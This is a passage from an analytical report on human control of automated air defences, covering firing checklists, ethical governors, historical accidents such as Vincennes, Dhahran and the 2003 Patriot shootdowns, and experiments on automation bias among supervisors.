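Requiring every condition also means that the base will not fire on some real attackers. If a real attacker meets each of the first five conditions with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The base would not fire on nearly a quarter of real attackers. Each extra condition usually protects more harmless aircraft, but it helps less if one cause can make a harmless aircraft meet several conditions. For example, an electrical fault can silence both the transponder and the radio, so the identity and warning conditions together may protect little better than one of them alone.

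### When every condition is met

Suppose one of the base's own fighters is returning from a raid after enemy fire has knocked out its transponder and radio. Both sides fly the same type of aircraft, so the fighter's radar matches one on the enemy list. The pilot can't hear the warnings and takes the shortest way home, flying over farmland straight at the runway at 250 metres a second. All six conditions are met at 40 kilometres, so launcher A fires at the friendly fighter.

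The software followed its instructions exactly when it fired on the damaged fighter. An officer who had taken a phone call about the damage ten minutes earlier would probably have waited, but the checklist has no place to enter the call. After the accident, the staff could add one, along with an exception for aircraft that slow down and lower their wheels. But an attacker who learned of the exception could also slow down and lower his wheels. CNAS calls this exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". Keeping the rules secret helps, though an enemy can learn a good deal about them by watching what the defence ignores.

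### Control exercised in advance

Supporters of automatic modes argue that the checklist is a form of human control because people chose the zone, wrote the conditions and activated the rule. Those people could rest, take legal advice and run simulations first, but an officer with 80 seconds to decide has no time to do so. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues for a wider framework for human control over the use of force. It recommends that international talks on autonomous weapons focus on preventing unintended engagements instead of on processes such as human control. On that view, a well-tested checklist would be better than a tired crew if it led to fewer friendly aircraft being shot down, even with no human approving each shot.

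Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that the two systems work within tight limits in relatively controlled environments, target munitions instead of people and let a human override them.

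The study disagrees, arguing that limits on a weapon's design and use should not outweigh a human decision about the particular target, and that parameters set by humans can still work in unpredictable ways. CNAS adds that nobody can map every way a complex system might interact with its operators, its surroundings and an enemy. The people who wrote the base's rule had thought about attackers and airliners, but not about a damaged fighter that looked like the enemy's. A mistake in the settings also spreads to every launcher that loads them, whereas different crews would rarely all make the same mistake.

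The people who write the rules seem to have more control when the situation they imagined closely matches the one the system encounters. The match is likely to be closer for a Phalanx gun on the open sea than for a checklist used to classify lone aircraft near a shared runway. Timing also matters, because an officer who checks the day's flight schedule and then activates a rule for ten minutes has much more control over the resulting shot than an engineer who chose the speed limit two years earlier.

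This suggests that permissions should expire. As with the Sanremo handbook's retained rules, a commander could activate automatic fire for one area and a short period, after which the system would again require approval to fire. A ten-minute permission wouldn't have saved the damaged fighter if it had arrived within that time, and crews who have to renew a permission six times an hour may start doing it without checking.

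### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the design of an "ethical governor" that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. An attack can proceed only if no encoded prohibition forbids it and at least one rule or order requires it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or aim point that would reduce it. If the remaining harm is too great relative to the target's military value, the governor blocks the attack.

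Arkin's team tested the idea in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing because of the location. Arkin argued that such a machine might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, if not perfectly, because it would feel no fear or anger and would not need to shoot first to protect itself.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, similarly argues that engineers can build the principles of the law of war into autonomous weapons, and that automatic target recognition can reduce mistakes caused by stress and lack of sleep. He also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they can select targets. This doesn't follow, because a weapon can select a target without being able to tell an airliner from a bomber, and the legal question is whether it can make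 that distinction.

Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that weighing civilian harm against military advantage can't be done by comparing numbers alone, because it depends on human judgement of each new situation. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has focused on the earlier step of identifying targets. He doubts that machines can reliably tell civilians from combatants, and if they can't, the governor would apply its rules to the wrong labels. In the case of the damaged fighter, a governor given the label "hostile" and the same six conditions would have allowed the missile launch.

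Still, a governor that can only block shots can prevent some wrongful attacks and can't cause new ones, provided engineers add it to a system that would otherwise fire and change nothing else. It may also block some necessary shots. The greater danger is that commanders would trust the governor enough to remove human approval, or to use the weapon in places where they wouldn't have used it before. If they removed human approval, the governor would have to be compared with the officer it replaced.

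A more modest version leaves the decision to an officer. Engineers have built a decision aid that checks a proposed strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement, then advises the officer. The weapon stays locked until every step on the aid's checklist succeeds. Participants in a multinational exercise praised the aid for reducing stress on the operator, but their praise is not evidence that its legal checks were right.

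### Newer attempts to encode the rules

ASIMOV, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Its contractors were announced in late 2024. One of them, CoVar, planned to represent a commander's intent and ethically difficult scenarios as a network of linked facts that both people and machines could read. ASIMOV's benchmarks could show, for example, that a system handles an empty sea well but a crowded airport badly. Their designers would still have to decide which answers count as correct, and experts may disagree about the cases that matter most.

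Large language models can also interpret a rule written in ordinary English, and can consider it together with the news, the flight schedule and a note about a damaged fighter. This addresses the worst weakness of a checklist, which ignores any information it has no field for. But a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the report, and it can give a fluent reason for a bad decision. A fixed threshold gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an investigator can check it afterwards. It would be safer to let a model draft the conditions and search for cases where they fail, then have officers and lawyers approve a fixed checklist before anyone uses it.

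Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certification before the government awards a contract. This would open design choices to review and give the military and Congress shared evidence about where a system is likely to fail. However, a certificate issued that early can't cover the zones, speed limits and weapon control orders that crews enter later. A system that passed its tests under "weapons tight" with wide civil corridors could behave very differently at the start of a war, after someone has changed the order to "weapons free" and closed the corridors.

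## What happened when automated air defences got it wrong?

An air defence can fail by attacking something harmless (a false alarm) or by letting a real attacker through (a miss). The best public evidence about both comes from official accident inquiries, some of which reconstructed events to the second.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing some 290 people. The ship's Aegis system recorded its radar data and most of the buttons operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

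The ship's radar detected the aircraft over the runway, 87 kilometres away. It was an Airbus on a scheduled flight, 27 minutes late, climbing normally and answering the coded challenge with a civilian code. Aegis recorded the climb and the code correctly, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Crews were under standing orders to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator gave the Airbus that label.

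About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a military code on a separate display and announced a possible F-14, an American-made fighter that Iran flew. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but his equipment picked up replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached. He left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day also let radio signals travel unusually far.

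From then on, the crew's picture of the aircraft drifted away from the data in their own computers.

| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the coded challenge | A civilian code throughout | At one point, a military code linked to F-14s |
| Height just before firing | About 12,000 feet and rising | Falling (the ship later reported 7,800 feet) |
| Speed just before firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots in the ship's later report |
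| Route | Inside its air corridor, a few miles off the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

One operator remembered the airliner being at an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators traced that figure to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

The ship could not fire its long-range missiles without a human decision. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. During that time he was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the combat centre. Rogers had told his superiors that he would engage the aircraft at 37 kilometres unless it turned away, but he held fire at that distance because his ship had detected no radar emissions from it. An officer called out that it might be a commercial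 flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

When the aircraft was less than about 28 kilometres away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His console would have shown it climbing, and so would that of the captain's air defence adviser, who passed the reports on without looking at his screen. The adviser later testified that data meant nothing to him then because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height. Captain Rogers turned the firing key, and 17 seconds later the first missile left the ship.

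Navy doctors who studied the testimony suggested that stress had caused "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit the event they expect. Partly because of this accident, the Navy later studied how officers assess aircraft and found a milder version of the same habit.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same airliner. Its captain decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was emitting no radar signals, and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much against ships. But his decision was much easier than that of the Vincennes's captain, because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and the Sides was not in a gun battle.

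The radio warnings were not much help. US ships sent five on a military frequency, although they had been briefed that airliners would not answer there, and four on the civilian distress frequency. The investigators found that such warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. They thought the pilots were probably not listening to the distress frequency because they were busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres.

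The crew's experience may also have misled them. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew judging by those challenges would expect a warplane, even though airliners were more common in the traffic as a whole. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July.

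The investigators blamed time pressure, stress and the surface battle, and found no negligence by US personnel. They held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a fight. They also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

Their superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an attacker could use a civilian code, fly in an air corridor and strike from 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, the airliner's crew had almost no way to show that it was harmless. The other reasons for suspicion were that the plane came from Bandar Abbas, flew towards the ship and did not answer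 the radio. Any airliner on that route would have done the same if its crew was not monitoring the distress frequency.

The United States was investigating its own ship, and the inquiry had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. It confirmed that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, yet Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran. The evidence that the Vincennes's data showed a civilian code and a climbing aircraft is stronger than the verdict on blame, because the Sides independently detected the same code and climb.

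### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the attack also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot missile was fired. The Patriot battery covering the area was switched on and its radar was working. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

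Patriot confirmed a target in stages. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The computer then checked only a small region of sky around that point, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the missile passed outside it and the computer did not track it.

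The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 3.6 million times:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

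A missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers nearly 700 metres in that time.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others. The program was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. The error would have cancelled out if it had affected both clock readings equally.

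Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after the system had been running for about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about 250% on the same scale. The battery's operating mode made no difference, because the computer had no confirmed target to show the crew or to engage by itself, so the crew had no decision to make in the last seconds.

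The Army could have prevented the failure in the two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, its Patriot office learned from Israeli data that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office had corrected software ready by 16 February. On 21 February it warned units that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. The designers had expected Patriot to move every few hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

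GAO's explanation of why the battery did not fire is convincing, because GAO checked the program and repeated the key calculations. Whether a working battery would have saved the soldiers is less certain, because Patriot seems to have performed badly against Scuds in that war.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It had just begun its descent when the missile hit, killing the pilot and navigator. Because the aircraft was British, Britain held the inquiry.

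According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery tracked the Tornado by radar and sent it a coded challenge, but got no reply. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The rules of engagement let the crew fire at such a missile in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

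The board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the aircrew could not see. It also blamed the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile and the battery's poor communications. The definition covered weapons from all over the world, although the battery faced only Iraq's, and was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The battery was operating on its own because much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them.

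The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used, which the board counted as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered that challenge either.

The crew had followed their rules and training. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waited when facing a real anti-radiation missile might not survive.

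On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and a battery in automatic mode fired after an order to come to "ready". Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions White's case.

The main public American account of the two losses is a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The full report is classified, and the summary gives no timeline for either engagement. The board found three shortcomings. First, the encrypted identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence units shared too little data, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically and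 relied on operators who had learned to trust the software.

The board thought this method would be needed against a heavy missile attack, but the 2003 war involved few missiles. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even if the software made a fatal mistake only once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two such mistakes on average.

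With two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, a pilot's average risk per flight was very low. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire would care much more about that rate than about the risk per flight.

### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq.

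Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed a chain of human errors in their final report in 2021. The unit had moved, and its crew had not properly realigned the radar with north, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message didn't reach the command centre. He was not supposed to fire without permission, but he launched two missiles. A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

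On this account, the radar detected a real aircraft, and the error came from how people had set up the system. Because the message was lost, the people who could have recognised the flight took no part in the decision. But the account comes from the state whose forces fired the missiles, and outsiders could not inspect the launcher. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was planned in advance, but it blamed senior Iranian officials much more than this account does, because they had kept the airspace open to airliners while expecting an American attack.

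### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser, which has an Aegis system like that of the Vincennes, mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for incoming missiles. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

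The Navy's investigation, published a year later, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. It blamed the combat centre's poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough, and too little training with the rest of the carrier's group. It also described problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The verdict was much harsher than the one on the Vincennes, although in both cases a captain under threat believed a mistaken account of the situation that other data contradicted.

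### Would more automation have helped?

Dhahran was a miss and the other five cases were false alarms. Machine errors and human errors appear together in nearly all of them.

| Case | What was wrong in the machine | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Accurate data, but large screens that did not show height | Misidentified the aircraft and reported a false descent |
| Dhahran | A growing error in the predicted position | Gave a vague warning and did not restart the computer |
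| Tornado | A false "missile" label | Chose broad criteria, then trusted the label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false "missile" label | Relied on largely automatic operation among thousands of friendly flights |
| Flight 752 | A false direction | Misaligned the radar and fired without permission |
| Gettysburg | Problems in identifying friendly aircraft | Fired despite conflicting information |

Most of the errors in the "machine" column also began with people. Engineers wrote the clock program that failed at Dhahran and chose the criteria for identifying missiles, which the Tornado met. A classification error can seem like the machine's fault because the person responsible made the decision years earlier and wasn't present when the error occurred.

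The Vincennes had correct data and its crew were wrong, but automatic firing would not necessarily have saved the airliner. The aircraft was already labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", was approaching the ship and had not answered the warnings. If the crew had set an automatic mode to fire on those conditions, Aegis would have shot down the same airliner, possibly sooner. Automation would have been more useful if it had shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing, or warned him that a spoken report contradicted the radar. Crowe recommended examining a display of this kind.

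At Dhahran, a simple automatic check could have helped. The computer already counted the hours since its last restart, so a program could have alerted the crew to restart it after eight hours. Requiring a human to approve each shot could not have helped, because there was no target to approve. The unit that shot down Flight 752 needed a similar check of its radar's alignment before it was allowed to fire, such as comparing a few tracks with known air routes.

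The 2003 shootdowns are the strongest argument for less automation, but narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, or a working transponder, might have saved the Tornado without changing how the crew and computer divided the work. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would also slow their response. Suppose a short delay prevents 90% of false alarms but lets 5% of real missiles through. In a war with 9 missiles and 2 false alarms, the delay would save 1.8 friendly aircraft on average and let through 0.45 missiles. With 500 missiles and the same 2 false alarms, it would still save 1.8 aircraft but let through 25 missiles. A delay that makes sense when few missiles are coming could be disastrous in a mass attack, so crews need to be able to change the setting and recognise when they should.

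Armed forces may also overcorrect after failing to stop an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark, which had not defended itself. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. The Vincennes investigators listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers in 1988. The Army may have overcorrected in a similar way with Patriot. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for 12 years, roughly since the Gulf War, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

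### The errors that nobody investigates

These cases are a very unrepresentative sample of what automated air defences do. Governments publish long inquiries when a defence kills the wrong people or fails to stop an attack that kills people on its own side. They seldom publish anything when a crew rejects a bad recommendation from the system, and a correct engagement may stay secret for decades.

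Studying only accidents makes human supervisors look worse than they are. Suppose a system wrongly recommends firing at 100 friendly aircraft, and crews refuse 95 times. The other five cases lead to accidents and inquiries, and in each the crew trusted the machine. Someone who read only those inquiries would conclude that supervision never works, although it worked 95% of the time. If the crews had refused only 10 times, there would be 90 accidents, but each inquiry might read much the same.

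The sample can also make human judgement look better than it is. Crews may often reject correct recommendations, but if the attacker then misses or turns away, nobody is likely to investigate. Missed threats are also easier to explain away than false alarms, because a missile that gets through might have beaten a good defence, whereas a destroyed airliner is plainly a mistake.

A few near misses have become public by accident. The U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry into the Vincennes mentions that, less than a month earlier, the frigate USS Halyburton had repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot obeyed the ship's order to turn and almost collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. The inquiry also recorded the Sides captain's correct judgement about flight 655. That judgement would probably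 not have become public if the Vincennes had held fire.

Better records would show how often crews and computers correct each other, and they can also prevent accidents. In 1991, American commanders did not use their Patriot data recorders, but Israeli commanders did, and their recordings revealed the shifting range gate two weeks before the attack on Dhahran.

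## Can a human supervisor catch the system's mistakes?

A supervisor needs several things to stop a wrongful shot, including enough time to examine the track, information that doesn't come from the system's analysis, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, human supervision offers little protection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but they had little information besides the computer's label and little practice at spotting false alarms.

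A supervisor's check adds little if it relies on the same data as the system. For example, if the system labels an aircraft "hostile" and the screen colours its track red because of that label, the supervisor can't use the colour to check the label, but a phone call to air traffic control could prove it wrong.

An officer may also have formal authority to reject the computer's recommendation but be unable to use it in practice. If he would lose his career for overruling the computer and letting a bomber through, but could blame the software for a bad recommendation he followed, he will probably follow it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision-support systems are particularly vulnerable to accountability problems, and that designers do not always recognise these problems.

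### Ten seconds for each track

Suppose ten tracks appear at once and the base's supervisor has 100 seconds to decide on all of them, an average of 10 seconds each. Suppose also that a proper check takes 22 seconds: 3 to read the data, 4 to compare the track with the flight schedule, and 15 to ask a neighbouring unit by radio. The supervisor can then check four tracks properly in 88 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds for each of the other six, enough time to do little more than press "accept".

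The effect of the time shortage depends on the operating mode. If the system fires unless someone vetoes the shot within 10 seconds, it will fire before the supervisor has finished a 22-second check. If it waits for approval, it may hold fire while a real attacker arrives.

A second supervisor would allow 20 seconds per track, which is still slightly too short, and both supervisors might need the same radio channel. Alternatively, the software could decide the six clearest tracks itself and pass the four doubtful ones to a single supervisor, who would have 25 seconds for each. This works well if the software's mistakes are among the tracks it finds doubtful. But if it has confidently labelled an airliner as a missile, the airliner will be among the six tracks that nobody checks.

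Averages can also make the workload look more manageable than it is. A supervisor who spends 22 seconds on each track and receives one every 30 seconds is busy 73% of the time and can keep up. If five tracks arrive together, the last one waits 88 seconds before he starts on it. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 22 kilometres in that time.

### The Navy's display for commanders under stress

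After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme on how stress affects decisions in a ship's combat centre. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's findings and a display that the researchers built in response.

Experienced officers made many mistakes in realistic simulations. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the exercise, whatever new information arrived. So the false report aboard the Vincennes that an aircraft was descending reflected a more general weakness of memory under pressure.

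The researchers chose to leave the decisions to the officers and designed the display to reduce how much they had to remember. It graphed each track's height and distance over time, so a commander could quickly see what an aircraft had been doing. A timeline showed the planned responses and when to carry them out. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions needed to accept it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, which the commander could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

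Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team ran two simulated missions with it and two without it, for 32 runs in total. The missions were peacekeeping tasks near a coast, with many ambiguous tracks appearing in a short time.

| Measure | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified late | About the same |
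| Defensive actions taken in time against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings sent and radars aimed at tracks | No difference |
| Messages exchanging basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The display therefore helped crews recognise and respond to real threats sooner. The results don't establish that it would prevent a shot at an airliner, because the researchers did not report how often teams fired at harmless aircraft. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but their ratings don't show that it prevented any. They also spent more time on the track data, graph and timeline than on the panel. The panel was meant for ambiguous cases in which the commander has time to think, so it would be least useful in a rushed engagement like that of the Vincennes.

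### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested computer advice for controllers of the Tomahawk, a US Navy missile for attacking targets on land. The Navy was developing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, so they would have to choose quickly which missile to send to a new target. The researchers gave 64 engineering undergraduates about an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one choice with the computer's ranking of the three best missiles and one without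 it. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer could not take some intelligence into account.

The ranking made students significantly faster. After allowing for differences between students, it accounted for about 37% of the remaining variation in decision time, which is a large effect. But it didn't make them significantly more accurate overall, and they made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2.4% of the time). The students with the wrong ranking also had conflicting information, which may itself have made their task harder. According to the paper, its test does not establish cause and effect.

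Professional training does not seem to stop people from being misled by wrong computer advice. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those given correct advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse.

A much larger experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with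 the most. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI knowledge correctly, so the results for the most knowledgeable participants are probably weak evidence about real experts.

A later study suggests that military personnel might perform this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

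Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the shape of the wings and tail. They then judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, before seeing any advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could tell when the advice was wrong.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
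| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a supervisor because it covers only the cases where the AI was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

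The rate of almost half in the last row may overstate how often people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but they count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. The number of rounds in the comparison is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with correct advice and who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer.

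The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task than the public, whose practice score was barely better than guessing. The estimates in the third row adjust for both differences, age and sex, but they can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots made AI and its mistakes far more familiar.

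The experiment may also understate the bias in a real combat centre. The participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a crew often sees the machine's label first. The cadets were also students earning a few bonus points, so their results may not carry over to serving officers who fear for their lives.

### Two services with similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how the US Army uses Patriot and the US Navy uses Aegis, which have similar automatic modes. It found that the Army's practices encouraged trust in the machine, while the Navy's encouraged reliance on people.

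Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Critics said the crews' training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Even in semi-automatic mode, where crews had to confirm engagements, they approved some against tracks that the computer had misidentified. Kahn and colleagues list Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War among the reasons crews trusted the system, but if critics of that record are right, most of that success did not happen.

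The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. A crew that distrusted the equipment could therefore still treat an airliner as hostile.

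The study notes that both approaches have failed at least once, in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes incident. The comparison can't establish which approach is safer, because the two services face different threats, have rarely fired these weapons in combat, and were in very different situations when their accidents occurred. But the study makes a good case that the same operating mode can give a human more or less control, depending on staffing and training.

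Newer software may be harder to supervise. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) identifies three main sources of danger in adding AI to the Navy's decision aids: AI systems can behave unexpectedly, their data can be unrepresentative or corrupted, and crews can trust them too much or too little. The paper recommends adjusting the level of automation to the time available and the risk commanders will accept, with more automation when time is very short.

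That advice is reasonable, but it removes the human check in the rushed situations where a false label is hardest to spot. The study therefore also recommends four kinds of safeguard. At the air base, an inherently safe design might include a launcher that can't turn towards the civil corridor. A safety reserve might be an extra five-kilometre margin around the corridor. A launcher that fails safely might hold fire when it loses contact with the base, and a procedural safeguard might require the crew to test the radar every morning. The first three don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake in time. The study analyses possible failures and did not test whether these safeguards reduce them.

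### Changing the display, the training and the pace

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that faults such as opacity are problems with the design rather than the operator, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in service. This is probably true of the sensors and the time available, but less true of training and doctrine, which the Army could have changed without rewriting Patriot's software.

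One proposal is to show supervisors how uncertain the system is. In the West Point experiment, participants were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the tested advisers and 4.6% with the untested ones. Members of the public barely distinguished between them, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This suggests that information about reliability can help people who have learned to use it. However, the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so following them could not improve accuracy. In real use, an uncertainty figure would help only if the system was well calibrated, and an overconfident figure could do more harm than none.

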